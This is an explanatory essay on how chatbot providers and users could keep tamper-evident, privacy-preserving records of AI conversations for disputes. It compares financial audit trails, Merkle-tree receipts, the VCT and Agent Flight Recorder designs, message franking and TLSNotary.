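The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, after a sudden stock market crash in May 2010 that regulators took months to reconstruct from separate records. The trail records each order in US-listed shares and options from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. The original plan also put customers' personal details, including Social Security numbers and dates of birth, in a central database. Critics feared that hackers would steal this data and that the government could watch the investments of people it did not suspect of anything.

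In 2020 the SEC let brokers replace Social Security numbers with coded identifiers and leave out account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it exempted them from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. Investigators can still see that one customer placed a suspicious series of orders through several brokers, because the customer's code is the same at each broker. If they need to know who the customer is, they ask a broker.

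This is good evidence that a system can support investigations without storing everyone's name next to their activity. The same design would suit a shared record of AI incidents, in which investigators might want to see that one model version had given 40 people the same wrong dose. But removing the account name would protect chatbot users much less than it protects investors. Unlike a trade, which is a few numbers, a chat can identify its writer without a name because people mention their employers, towns and illnesses.

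### What financial firms do with AI chats

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, has applied its existing rules to AI. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) calls those rules technologically neutral and says that a firm using a chatbot to communicate with investors should supervise and retain those sessions as securities law requires. For other uses, the report says monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

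So the rules treat an investor's conversation with a broker's chatbot much like her emails with a human broker, while keeping the log of an employee asking an AI to summarise a report is closer to a recommended practice. The line between the two is not always clear. If the employee pastes the summary into an email to a client, the firm must keep the email, but whether it must also keep the prompt could depend on that undefined phrase from 1961. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports the view of a panel convened by a technology firm that neither the SEC nor FINRA had AI-specific retention rules by that summer.

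More of these records will exist soon. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA's latest report, published in December 2026, also suggests keeping detailed activity logs for AI agents.

### A bank's chatbot and a companion chatbot

Suppose a customer asks his bank's chatbot whether he can withdraw his savings early without a penalty. The chatbot says yes, and the bank then charges him €900. The bank already knows who he is, and he expects it to keep records of his money. A regulator can inspect those records. The conversation is mostly about one account, and he is probably the person who most wants it kept. If the bank kept it for five years and gave him a copy on request, he would lose little privacy and could get his €900 back.

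Suppose a lonely 19-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year. She describes her family, her sex life and a period when she considered suicide. If she is harmed, one of those conversations might matter a great deal, as the final messages did in the Garcia case. But a five-year rule would preserve all of them, including what she said about people who have never used the service. The company may have no regulator that inspects its archive, and Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown that such an archive can end up as the main asset for sale. Telling her at the start that the service records everything would be more honest, but the recording would still be disproportionate, and the warning might stop her from mentioning suicide to anyone.

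Conversations with a bank and with an AI companion differ in more than the sensitivity of a typical message. A bank customer may explain that he needs money because his marriage has ended, and a companion's user may ask about a savings account. Finance law avoids sorting messages one by one mainly because its duties apply to the firm and its business. A broker must keep a routine email about a client's order, but OpenAI has no duty under Rule 17a-4 to keep a user's question about which shares to buy, because it isn't acting as a broker.

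That approach would transfer fairly well to businesses that use chatbots for a defined service, such as a pharmacy whose chatbot answers questions about its medicines. The pharmacy could tell patients about the log, limit it to that service and give them copies. Pharmacies already keep prescription records, so recording the advice would extend that practice only modestly, although a health log needs stronger security than a record of share orders.

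A finance-style rule transfers badly to a general chatbot. The provider would have to keep everything, or use software to scan every conversation for what looks like medical or financial advice. Scanning would store less text, but it would create a new record of who has been asking about their health. If the woman in the medicine case asked a pharmacy's chatbot, the rule could have saved her conversation with a reasonable loss of privacy, but if she asked a general one, it would have had to save nearly everybody else's conversations as well.

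## How can a hash prove a conversation without exposing it?

A chatbot provider could prepare for disputes without archiving users' conversations. It could keep one 32-byte hash for each question and its answer, and leave the text with the user. If the user complained later, anybody could check her copy against the hash. This works only if nobody can recover the text from the hash and the provider can't replace the hash once a dispute starts.

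### Hiding the text

An attacker can easily guess a short answer from its plain hash. Suppose the provider publishes the hash of a one-sentence answer about how many tablets of a medicine someone can take. An attacker could combine 1,000 medicines, 20 doses and 500 ways of phrasing the advice into 10 million candidate sentences. A laptop calculates several million SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could check them all within seconds. If the hash also covered the time of the answer to the nearest second, there would be 86,400 times as many candidates for each day searched. A graphics card that calculates a billion hashes a second could still check a day's candidates in about 15 minutes.

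The salted commitments introduced earlier prevent this. For each exchange *i*, with 32 random bytes *rᵢ* as the salt, the provider calculates

*Cᵢ* = Hash(*rᵢ* ‖ *mᵢ*)

where the record *mᵢ* has separate fields for the question, the answer, the time and the model's configuration. Even an attacker who guessed the record exactly would have to find the right salt among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to confirm the guess.

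### Keeping the exchanges in order

With separate commitments, somebody could still drop an exchange or rearrange the conversation. A hash chain prevents this by linking each exchange to the one before it:

*Eᵢ* = Hash(*Eᵢ₋₁* ‖ *Cᵢ*), starting from *E₀* = 0

Suppose the conversation in the medicine case had three exchanges. The woman mentions a kidney complaint, the chatbot tells her to take twelve tablets a day, and it then corrects this to two. *E₃* depends on all three exchanges, so removing or reordering any of them would change it. To prove that the chatbot told her to take twelve tablets, she reveals *m₂*, *r₂* and *E₁*. Her kidney complaint stays private because *E₁* is only a hash.

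She could also hide the correction, because *E₂* doesn't depend on anything that came later. If the provider still had *C₃* and *E₃*, it could show that *E₃* = Hash(*E₂* ‖ *C₃*), and therefore that the conversation continued. A court could then ask her for the next exchange. But if the provider had erased the text, it couldn't prove that the exchange contained a correction.

### One root for everyone's exchanges

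The provider also has to commit publicly to these values, or it could change them later. It can combine them in a Merkle tree and publish only the root, a single value, instead of each one. A short proof can then show that an item was included in the tree.

Suppose the provider handles four exchanges in one minute, from four different users. It turns each chain value into a leaf:

*L* = Hash(0 ‖ *E*)

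It then joins the leaves in pairs until only the root *R* remains:

*N₁₂* = Hash(1 ‖ *L₁* ‖ *L₂*)

*N₃₄* = Hash(1 ‖ *L₃* ‖ *L₄*)

*R* = Hash(1 ‖ *N₁₂* ‖ *N₃₄*)

Suppose *L₂* comes from the woman's question about her dose, and the other leaves come from strangers' questions about a recipe, a tax form and a poem. Her proof consists of *L₁* and *N₃₄*. A checker calculates *L₂* from her text, her salt and *E₁*, combines it with *L₁* to get *N₁₂*, combines that with *N₃₄*, and compares the result with the published root. If she has changed the chatbot's "two" to "twelve", the result won't match. The checker learns nothing about the recipe, the tax form or the poem.

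The zeros and ones follow Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites. Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper described it in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Laurie explains in a later draft that leaves and joined pairs need different hash calculations. Otherwise, somebody could pass off a joined pair as a leaf.

Doubling the number of exchanges adds only one hash to each proof:

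| Exchanges in the tree | Hashes in a proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 (2¹⁰) | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 (2³⁰) | 30 | 960 bytes |

Without the tree, a user might have to download all 2³⁰ leaves, about 34 GB, to check one exchange. Working systems can need somewhat larger proofs. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to AI agents, cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

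The provider signs each root, gets a trusted timestamp for it and publishes it. At one root a minute, a year's roots would take up only 17 MB. After publication, the provider can't insert a warning into the conversation of 3 March without changing the root. It could still rewrite an exchange before its root is published, so publishing roots more often leaves less time for tampering.

A dishonest provider could also show its users one root and a court another. Outside parties can make this harder by signing the roots they have seen. In the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a newer design for website certificates, other organisations check that a log is operating correctly and add their own signatures. A university or consumer group could do this for a chatbot provider without seeing any conversations.

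### The signed receipt

The woman's receipt for the second exchange would contain:

- the salt *r₂* and the previous chain value *E₁* (64 bytes)
- the hashes that connect her leaf to the root (960 bytes in a tree of 2³⁰ exchanges)
- the root, its time and the provider's signature (about 100 bytes)

The receipt is just over 1 KB, plus the text itself. She has to keep the text exactly as the provider hashed it, because if her phone replaces a straight apostrophe with a curly one, the hash will no longer match. The app should therefore save the text and the receipt in one file.

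The root doesn't exist until the minute ends, and she may close the app before then. The provider can therefore sign *C₂* immediately, with a promise to include it in the next tree. If the proof never arrives, she can use the signed promise as evidence against the provider. The provider should save the commitment safely before sending the promise, or a crash could leave her with a promise the provider can't keep. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a similar problem for receipts that record policy decisions about AI, including whether the system can recover a record after acknowledging it.

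### After the user deletes the chat

In the medicine case, the provider erases the text and salt by 9 April but keeps the commitment. If the woman has saved the text and the receipt, she can still prove the wording on 20 June without the provider's help. This works even if the provider has gone bankrupt, as long as the published root and the provider's public key are still available.

If she kept the text but lost the receipt, nobody could recalculate the commitment, because the salt would be gone. Her copy would be no better than an unsigned export. If nobody kept the text, the commitment would show only that the provider had recorded something, not what it said.

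When the provider erases a chat's text, it should erase the salt too. Keeping the salt would help users who forgot to save it, but anyone who stole it along with the hash could test guesses about what the deleted chat said. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data depends mainly on who can link it to a person.

For stronger privacy, the provider could erase the individual commitments and keep only the roots. The woman's receipt would still work, but the provider could no longer show that another exchange followed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the commitments until the usual deadline for suing has passed, then erase them. The IETF's draft on website certificates similarly allows logs to drop long-expired entries without disrupting existing users.

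### Earlier secure logs and how attackers get around them

Most of these techniques are decades old. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect a computer's existing log entries from a hacker who takes it over. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. A hacker who breaks in on Tuesday finds Tuesday's key but can't calculate Monday's from it, so he can't rewrite Monday's entries undetected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this kind of protection for logs.

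Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can protect entries written after the break-in, because the hacker then controls what the computer writes. Their design relies on a separate trusted machine that holds the first key and can calculate all the later ones. A provider that ran both machines could rewrite its own log. Users in a dispute with the provider therefore need something it can't take back, such as a published root.

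Ma and Tsudik describe two attacks on this type of log. In one, a truncation attack, the hacker deletes the most recent entries, which are the ones most likely to record the break-in. The remaining chain is still valid, so nobody notices the deletion unless they know how long the chain should be. The woman would be doing much the same if she presented *E₂* and left out the correction.

The other attack works against anyone who checks only the newest entry's authentication code. A hacker changes entries from before the break-in and recalculates the chain. He can't forge the old entries' codes, but he can produce a valid one for the newest entry, so the altered log passes that check. The trusted machine detects the changes only when it checks every entry.

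Ma and Tsudik address this by combining the signatures on all entries into one running signature and erasing the separate ones. If a hacker removes the last ten entries, the combined signature no longer matches those that remain. Publishing roots frequently gives chat logs similar protection, except for exchanges since the latest root.

### VCT's three layers

VCT, which Xing and colleagues proposed in June 2026, adapts these techniques to the way people use chatbots. It builds a separate structure for each account:

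1. The exchanges on each branch form a hash chain, so the last hash covers the whole branch.
2. The last hashes of all the branches in a conversation form a Merkle tree, which gives the conversation a root.
3. The roots of all the user's conversations form another Merkle tree, which gives the account a root.

In the earlier example of the edited kidney question, answers A, B and C would be on three branches of one conversation. Removing the branch that ended in B would change both the conversation root and the account root. Unlike a single chain, VCT could therefore help an investigator who needs to know everything the user read.

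After each exchange, the provider calculates the new account root, signs it and sends the user's device a proof of what changed. The device checks the proof against the last root it accepted, then signs the new root. It only has to store the latest root and signatures, some timestamps and its keys. The user's signing key is derived from her password and a secret stored on her devices, so someone who steals only the password or only the secret can't sign for her.

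The joint signature prevents the provider from quietly adding an exchange to a user's account, but it also makes it harder for the user to deny her own messages. If Jonathan Rinderknecht had used VCT, prosecutors could have shown that his devices had signed an account root covering his question about cigarettes. A receipt signed only by the provider would be enough for most incident claims and would give prosecutors less to use against the user.

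VCT also has a privacy weakness. Its formula has no separate salt. The model settings include a nonce, a number meant for one use, but Xing and colleagues don't require it to be long or secret, and the settings in their tests consist only of a model name and a temperature. They also propose to publish each account's root. If a new account contained one short exchange, an outsider might be able to guess that exchange from the root. Outsiders could also see when an account was active, because its root would change with every exchange. A provider could fix both problems by adding a random salt to each exchange, combining all account roots into one shared tree, and publishing only that tree's root.

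### Deleted conversations in VCT

When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a marker:

*D* = Hash("DEL_SESSION" ‖ *old root* ‖ *time of deletion*)

The provider removes or hides the text but permanently keeps the old root, the marker and the time. The woman's account would show that she had deleted a conversation on 10 March. If she had kept the text and the other data that went into the hashes, she could recalculate the old root and then the marker. The missing salt is a more serious problem here, because the old root of a conversation with only one exchange is just the hash of that exchange. Anyone who obtained that root could test guesses about a chat she thought was gone.

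VCT handles deletions one at a time. Before deleting a conversation, a device must have the account's latest root, and the user's other devices must accept the deletion before they can add anything else. This avoids confusion when the user deletes a conversation on her phone while her laptop is still adding to it.

### Different histories on different devices

A dishonest provider might show the twelve-tablet answer on the woman's phone and leave it out of the history on her laptop. In VCT, her devices can detect this by bringing themselves up to date, pausing all chats, and then comparing their signed account roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, she has two conflicting histories, both signed by the provider.

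A device also checks for exchanges that arrive late. Suppose the phone updates at noon, and the provider later sends an exchange from 11.50 that the update should have included. The phone rejects the exchange and treats it as evidence that the provider had withheld something. But comparing roots requires at least two devices, so it doesn't help someone who uses a chatbot only on her phone.

The check that Xing and colleagues propose for outsiders seems too weak. It treats any two different account roots with valid signatures as proof that the provider showed inconsistent histories. But an honest provider signs a new root after every exchange, so a user could falsely accuse it by submitting Monday's and Tuesday's roots. The provider could defend itself with the record of updates that VCT requires it to keep, so an outsider should ask for that record before believing the accusation.

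### Sharing part of a conversation

A VCT user can also share selected exchanges with proof that they are genuine:

1. She picks the exchanges, and the provider proves to her device that they belong to an account root that both of them have signed.
2. The provider links the chosen exchanges into a new, independent chain and signs the last hash.
3. Her device checks the chain and signs the same hash.

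The recipient gets the exchanges, the last hash, the time and both signatures, and can check them without contacting the provider. Deleting the original conversation doesn't affect this package. If the woman had made one before 10 March, she could have used it on 20 June. But she would have needed the provider's signature, so she couldn't have waited until the dispute began.

The new chain contains no link to the exchanges she leaves out. She could share the twelve-tablet answer without the correction, and the recipient would see a valid signature from the provider but nothing to show that the conversation continued. The package would be more useful if it also included each exchange's position and the conversation's length at the time.

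### How VCT performed

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a laptop processor, with accounts of 5, 20 and 100 conversations averaging five exchanges each. It detected all the tampering they tried, including altered and missing exchanges, substituted signatures and conflicting histories. With very short texts, adding an exchange took about 0.3 milliseconds in a nearly empty account and about 7 milliseconds in the largest. With realistic texts and 20 conversations, adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds, and combining changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. These figures exclude network and disk delays, but users who already wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice a few extra milliseconds.

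The security data added 0.9 percent to the storage needed for very long exchanges, each with about 21 KB of text and file details, or perhaps 3,000 words or more. The security data totaled about 21 KB for the whole account, or roughly 200 bytes per exchange, so it would add closer to 10 percent to a more ordinary exchange of 2 KB. That is still little storage, but the data would accumulate over the years, and the tests didn't cover long use.

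VCT assumes that everyone has the correct public keys and that a user's devices can communicate securely. It doesn't specify how to replace a stolen key or cancel one that people should no longer trust. The prototype also hashes leaves and joined pairs in its trees the same way, whereas Certificate Transparency adds a 0 byte before hashing a leaf and a 1 byte before hashing a pair. A provider could easily fix the hashing, but replacing keys across hundreds of millions of accounts would require a system that is much harder to build.

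### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) applies similar techniques to AI agents. Its design records what an agent proposed to do, which safety rules the system checked, whether a human approved, what the agent then did and what changed as a result. It also records the documents and software the agent used, and any other agent that gave it the task. This covers much of what investigators need beyond a transcript, but it deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

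The recorder links events in a chain and puts every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then combines each tree's root *Mₜ* with the result for the previous tree:

*Rₜ* = Hash(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

Only this 32-byte value and a link to the previous one go onto a public blockchain. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed:

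| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published roots too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a different history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect when the final event was changed or deleted, because no later event depended on it. Without a published root, no version could detect that the entire history had been replaced, since the replacement was also internally consistent. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed.

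Recording an event typically took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The cost depends on the number of roots, not on how many events each one covers, so a chatbot provider that published one root a minute at the lower price would pay about $1,200 a year however many conversations it handled.

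They argue that a blockchain is the only option they compared that lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand whom to trust. That is an advantage when two companies' agents cause damage together. It matters less to chatbot users in the EU, where the law already presumes that qualified timestamps are accurate. A European court would probably accept a qualified timestamp more readily than a blockchain entry.

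The recorder encrypts the content of each event separately, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events in a batch of 100 and keep the other 97 secret. But the operator calculates all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and a court that obtained the batch key could read all 100 events. Destroying the key to one event also achieves nothing if the operator can calculate it again from the batch key, so a chatbot provider that wanted to delete an event would have to erase the encrypted text as well.

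### If the provider cheats or loses its key

A provider can defeat all of these designs by never recording an exchange. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives every event. A chatbot user is in a slightly better position because she can notice a missing receipt. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling intend for browsers to eventually refuse website certificates that don't appear in a log. A chat app could likewise warn the user about any answer without a receipt.

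An exchange could also go unrecorded without any dishonesty. VCT records an exchange only after the provider has returned the complete answer. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so the woman could read "take twelve tablets" just before her connection dropped and never receive a receipt. The provider might later argue that the missing receipt proves the exchange never happened, which would leave her worse off than if receipts didn't exist. Providers should therefore sign partial answers too, and courts shouldn't treat a missing receipt as strong evidence that the user is lying.

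Suppose instead that the screen shows "twelve" while the provider commits to "two". Like an examiner's hash under Rule 902(14), the commitment can show only that the text hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warned, about his own design, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

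The woman's device can catch the lie by calculating the hash from the text on the screen. But the provider normally writes the app, and an app that displays a false answer could also falsely report that the check succeeded. She would need to check the receipt with software from someone other than the provider, ideally on the same day. Checking the model's name in the record requires a separate kind of audit.

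A thief who stole the signing key in May could sign a fake receipt and date it 3 March. If receipts relied on the signature alone, the provider could cast doubt on every genuine one, including the woman's. The published roots prevent this. Her receipt leads to a root that an independent service timestamped on 3 March, and the thief can't add anything to that tree. He could still produce convincing receipts for exchanges after the theft, until the provider told people to stop trusting the key. Neither VCT nor *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* provides a way to announce this, and a working service would need one.

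If the provider loses its private key but no one steals it, old receipts remain valid, because checking them requires only the public key. The provider has to create a new key for future receipts and prove that it owns it.

### If the user supplied the harmful words

Suppose the woman wrote, "Repeat after me: take twelve tablets a day," and the chatbot repeated it. Her receipt would be genuine, but it would include her message, so a reader could see that she had told the chatbot what to say. She could hide the instruction by giving it in the first exchange ("When I ask about my dose, say twelve") and sharing only the second. The chain would show that an earlier exchange existed, and the provider could demand to see it. VCT's sharing package would not show that the earlier exchange existed.

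She could also put the instruction in her custom settings. VCT's record of an exchange has no specific field for these settings or for memories from earlier chats. A provider could add a 32-byte salted commitment covering everything the model received before it answered. The commitment wouldn't reveal the instructions to strangers, but she would have to produce them to show the full context. If both she and the provider had deleted them, nobody could tell whether they were harmless.

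A badly designed record would even let her move her own words into the chatbot's answer. Suppose she types "What is the most I can take? Twelve tablets a day." and the chatbot replies "Please check with a pharmacist." VCT's formula joins the question and the answer without specifying a marker between them. If a programmer followed it literally, she could move "Twelve tablets a day." to the start of the answer, and the hash would still match. Separate fields with recorded lengths prevent this. Agent Flight Recorder uses a standard data format that keeps fields separate.

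Some services let users edit the chatbot's replies, as Character.AI said Sewell Setzer had done. VCT covers new questions, edited questions and regenerated answers, but it has no operation for edited replies. A service that allows them would have to keep the hash of the original reply and label the edited version as the user's text, or it could end up signing text that its model didn't generate.

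## Can users hold proof of their own conversations?

Only a provider can issue signed receipts, and a user who wants evidence may not be able to wait until one does. Users can already download an export, timestamp it themselves, or pay an expert to record the chat. Each of these copies proves something different and requires a sceptic to trust different people.

| The user's copy | What it proves | Whom a sceptic must trust |
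|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export | Very little, unless the provider still has a log to compare it with | The user |
| Export that the user hashes and timestamps | That the file existed by a certain date | The user for the words, the timestamping service for the date |
| Capture by a forensic examiner | What the service displayed in her account that day | The examiner and the provider |
| Export signed by the provider | That the provider vouched for these words | The provider, and whoever guards its key |

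For any of these, the woman in the medicine case would have had to copy her chat by 10 March, before she deleted it.

Like a screenshot, a timestamp on a user's own file wouldn't prove that the chatbot wrote the text in it. If the chatbot told her on 3 March to take two tablets, she could change "two" to "twelve" in a second copy, get timestamps for both files that evening, and show only the altered copy in June.

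The date still makes forgery less likely, because she wasn't ill on 3 March and would have had to plan the fraud before there was an injury to sue over. An app could make forgery harder by timestamping her whole history every night. To fake the chat, she would then have had to start a false history on the day of the chat and keep it consistent for months.

A forensic examiner can testify to a conversation in addition to the user. HaystackID (2026), a company that collects digital evidence for lawsuits, launched a product in August that records businesses' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. The company says the product saves the user's identity, the times, the prompts and the answers, and hashes each record as the system creates it. US courts admit screenshots on a user's word, so the company's head of forensics, John Wilson, misdescribes US law when he says that "a chat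 log is not evidence". However, an examiner's record would probably persuade more jurors than a screenshot.

An examiner could do the same for one person by logging in to her account with her and recording the pages as the provider's server sends them, but few people would pay for this over a question about tablets.

A signed export would take less work, because the provider already makes the file and would only have to sign it. The provider should sign each conversation separately. If it signed the whole ZIP file, the woman would have to hand over her entire history to prove one answer.

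### How Facebook checks messages it cannot read

Facebook had to solve a similar problem for encrypted messages. Its servers can't read them, so when somebody reports a threat, the company needs a way to tell whether the sender really wrote it. Its solution, message franking, has four steps:

1. The sender's app picks a random key *k* and uses it to calculate a hash of the message, *c* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). It encrypts the message and *k* together for the recipient and sends *c* alongside.
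2. Facebook can't read the message, but it uses a secret key of its own to calculate an authentication code for *c*. It then passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message, recalculates *c*, and rejects the message if the two values differ.
4. If the recipient reports the message, her app sends Facebook the text, *k*, *c* and the code. Facebook recalculates *c* and the code to confirm that they match.

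The recipient can't invent a message, because she would have to find a different text that gives the same *c*. Her app would reject a message that nobody can report in step 3, so the sender can't send one. The extra hash makes encryption take about 1.5 times as long, which nobody would notice with a text message.

Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Message Franking*, credit Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart with working out exactly what the encryption has to guarantee. Dodis and colleagues then broke the version that Facebook used for attachments. It used a faster kind of encryption that lets a sender prepare one encrypted file that opens as two different pictures with two different keys. A malicious user could therefore send an objectionable image that the recipient couldn't report.

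A chatbot provider reads the messages, but once it has erased them, it is in the same position as Facebook. It could use a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each exchange, give the code to the user, and keep only the key. If the woman brought her text and code to the provider in June, the provider could use the key to confirm that the code was its own, without having stored anything about the chat.

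However, only someone with the secret key can check the code, and here that is the company she is complaining about. It could refuse to check, or say that it had lost the key. A court could order it to run the check in front of an expert, but that is a lot of effort for a dispute over one answer about tablets.

### Proof without the website's help

TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, assures a user that a page came from the real website, but it doesn't give her proof she can show to others. According to TLSNotary, an open-source project, TLS gives the server no way to sign the page for anybody else. The browser and the server share the same secret keys, so the user could use them to make a false page that passes every check.

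TLSNotary gets around this by splitting the keys between the user and a third party. So does a similar system that Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, designed at Cornell. DECO works roughly as follows:

1. The user's device and the third party, called the verifier, open a connection to the website together. Each holds only part of the key that authenticates the data.
2. They calculate the encrypted request jointly, with a method that hides each one's secrets from the other. The verifier doesn't learn the user's password or question.
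3. When the encrypted response arrives, the user's device sends the verifier a copy that commits her to it. Only then does the verifier release its part of the key.
4. The user's device checks and decrypts the response. It can then prove to the verifier that chosen parts of the text are genuine, without revealing the rest.

The user can't forge the response because she doesn't have the whole key when she commits to it. The website doesn't have to cooperate or change anything, and according to TLSNotary (2026), the website can't detect that a third party is involved.

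The main weakness is that somebody has to act as the verifier while the connection is open. According to TLSNotary, the verifier needs to trust nobody else, but anyone who was absent has to trust the verifier. The judge hearing the woman's case was absent on 3 March, so the woman would have needed a notary, an independent verifier who signs a statement for others to check later. If the notary were her brother, the two of them could forge any answer.

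The method is also slow. DECO took 2.85 seconds to open the connection, 2.52 seconds to send the request and 3 to 13 seconds to produce the proof. In August 2025, TLSNotary needed about 5 seconds for a 10 KB response in a separate program and about 10 seconds in a browser. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives 3.6 to 15.5 seconds for a short question and answer, depending on the connection. The user's device has to upload about 30 MB, roughly 10,000 times the size of the text, which takes most of a minute on a slow home connection.

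TLSNotary's newer proxy mode cuts the time to one or two seconds. The verifier connects to the website and relays the encrypted data. But the website may block the verifier's address if it belongs to a data centre, and the verifier learns which site the user is visiting (TLSNotary, *Server Identity Privacy*). Anyone who can redirect the verifier's connection to an impostor site can also fool the verifier. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* calls this a well-understood attack on TLS in general. For a court case, the slower mode seems better despite the wait.

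### Does this work with chatbots?

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested TLSNotary on several AI services by sending short messages and measuring how long each answer took with and without a notary.

| Model | Seconds without a notary | First message with a notary | 32nd message with a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
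| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

Most people would tolerate these delays for a medical question, though perhaps not for every chat. The test computers were in a data centre with very fast connections, so a phone would be slower. The delay grows as a conversation gets longer, because software that uses a model through an API usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. Resending also makes size limits a problem, since the public notary in the test accepted only 4 KB of uploads per session, or about 700 words.

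Resending the earlier turns also makes fraud possible, because the user's software supplies them and could make them up, including the model's answers. A proof of the fifth answer would show that the server received a certain history and replied to it, but not that the model wrote the four earlier answers, unless each had its own proof.

A proof also covers only what the server at the other end sent. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through another company, RedPill, so their proofs would show what RedPill sent. If RedPill had changed OpenAI's answer, the proof would still be valid. They built the system to stop people who run AI agents from faking the agents' decisions, and they assume that the AI service is honest.

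Ordinary ChatGPT users have an advantage over API customers because the service saves their chats and can display them again. A user could open an old conversation weeks later with a notary watching and prove what the provider's server shows at that time. The Raines could in principle have done this after they found their son's chats, if they could still open his account. It would have worked for the woman until 10 March. On a service that lets users edit the chatbot's replies, however, this method might prove only what somebody had typed in.

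Commercial tools are starting to appear. Reclaim Protocol advertises one that lets ChatGPT users prove to another company what their email address and saved memories are, without OpenAI's help. Proof of saved memories could be useful in a dispute over hidden context, but the page advertising the tool doesn't offer proof of whole conversations.

The technology isn't quite ready for use in court. PSE, the Ethereum research group behind TLSNotary, planned a production release for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their system raises legal questions because it can export data that a website never agreed to release.

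### Revealing only the relevant turns

The woman might want to prove what answer she got about her dose without revealing what she asked next about her marriage. She can do that if each exchange has its own salted commitment. TLSNotary and DECO also let her hide individual words within an exchange.

Users who can reveal any part of a message can misrepresent what it said. If the chatbot wrote, "Do not take twelve tablets a day," a user could reveal only the last five words, with valid proof that they came from the provider's server. A sensible format would make a whole message the smallest unit that a user can reveal.

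She could also pass off her own words as the chatbot's. When a chat service displays a conversation, its server sends both sides, so "take twelve tablets" might come from her question. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of trick a context-integrity attack. To prevent it, they propose proving where the revealed text sits in the page's data as well as the text itself. A checker could then require that the words come from the field for the chatbot's answer.

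Missing messages are harder to deal with. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, give an example in which every reported message is genuine. Bob sends Alice a reply to an earlier message. If Alice leaves out that earlier message when she reports him, he appears to be mocking her for a loss. Facebook's method would verify each message she submitted but would not show that one was missing.

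In their solution, the platform counts the messages each person sends and receives, and authenticates the current counts along with each message. For a conversation between two people, the platform stores only four numbers. A moderator can then see how many messages are missing between the ones in a report. Alice can still hide the text of a private message by withholding its key, but the moderator sees a blank in its place.

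A chatbot would need only one counter per conversation. The provider would have to keep the final count after deleting the chat so that a reader could tell whether anything followed the twelve-tablet answer, but a thief who stole the count would learn almost nothing from it.

Readers also have to understand what a gap means, and Namavari and Ristenpart say that nobody has worked out how to show this clearly to ordinary users. The other side in a court case can demand the missing turns, but people on social media will probably share the picture of the twelve-tablet answer and ignore the blank above it.

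### What happens when someone steals the proof?

Cryptographers have spent decades trying to prevent the kind of proof the woman needs. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, deliberately uses shared keys so that Bob knows a message came from Alice but can't prove it to anyone else, because he could have calculated the same authentication code himself. TLS has much the same property, which is why TLSNotary has to split the keys.

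Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described what happens without this protection on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020). Mail servers sign outgoing email under a system called DKIM, which helps other servers block spam. Servers need the signature for a few hours at most, but it stays in the mailbox for years. When WikiLeaks published emails stolen in 2016 from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, it used the signatures to show readers that the emails were real. In 2020, when journalists doubted the origin of an email from 2015, a security researcher verified it in the same way.

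Green argued that this makes stolen email more valuable to blackmailers, and that Google's customers never asked for it. He wanted Google to change its signing keys regularly and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a signature on one would no longer prove it was genuine. diziet later released a tool that lets people who run their own mail servers automatically change their keys and publish the old private ones (*DKIM*, 2023).

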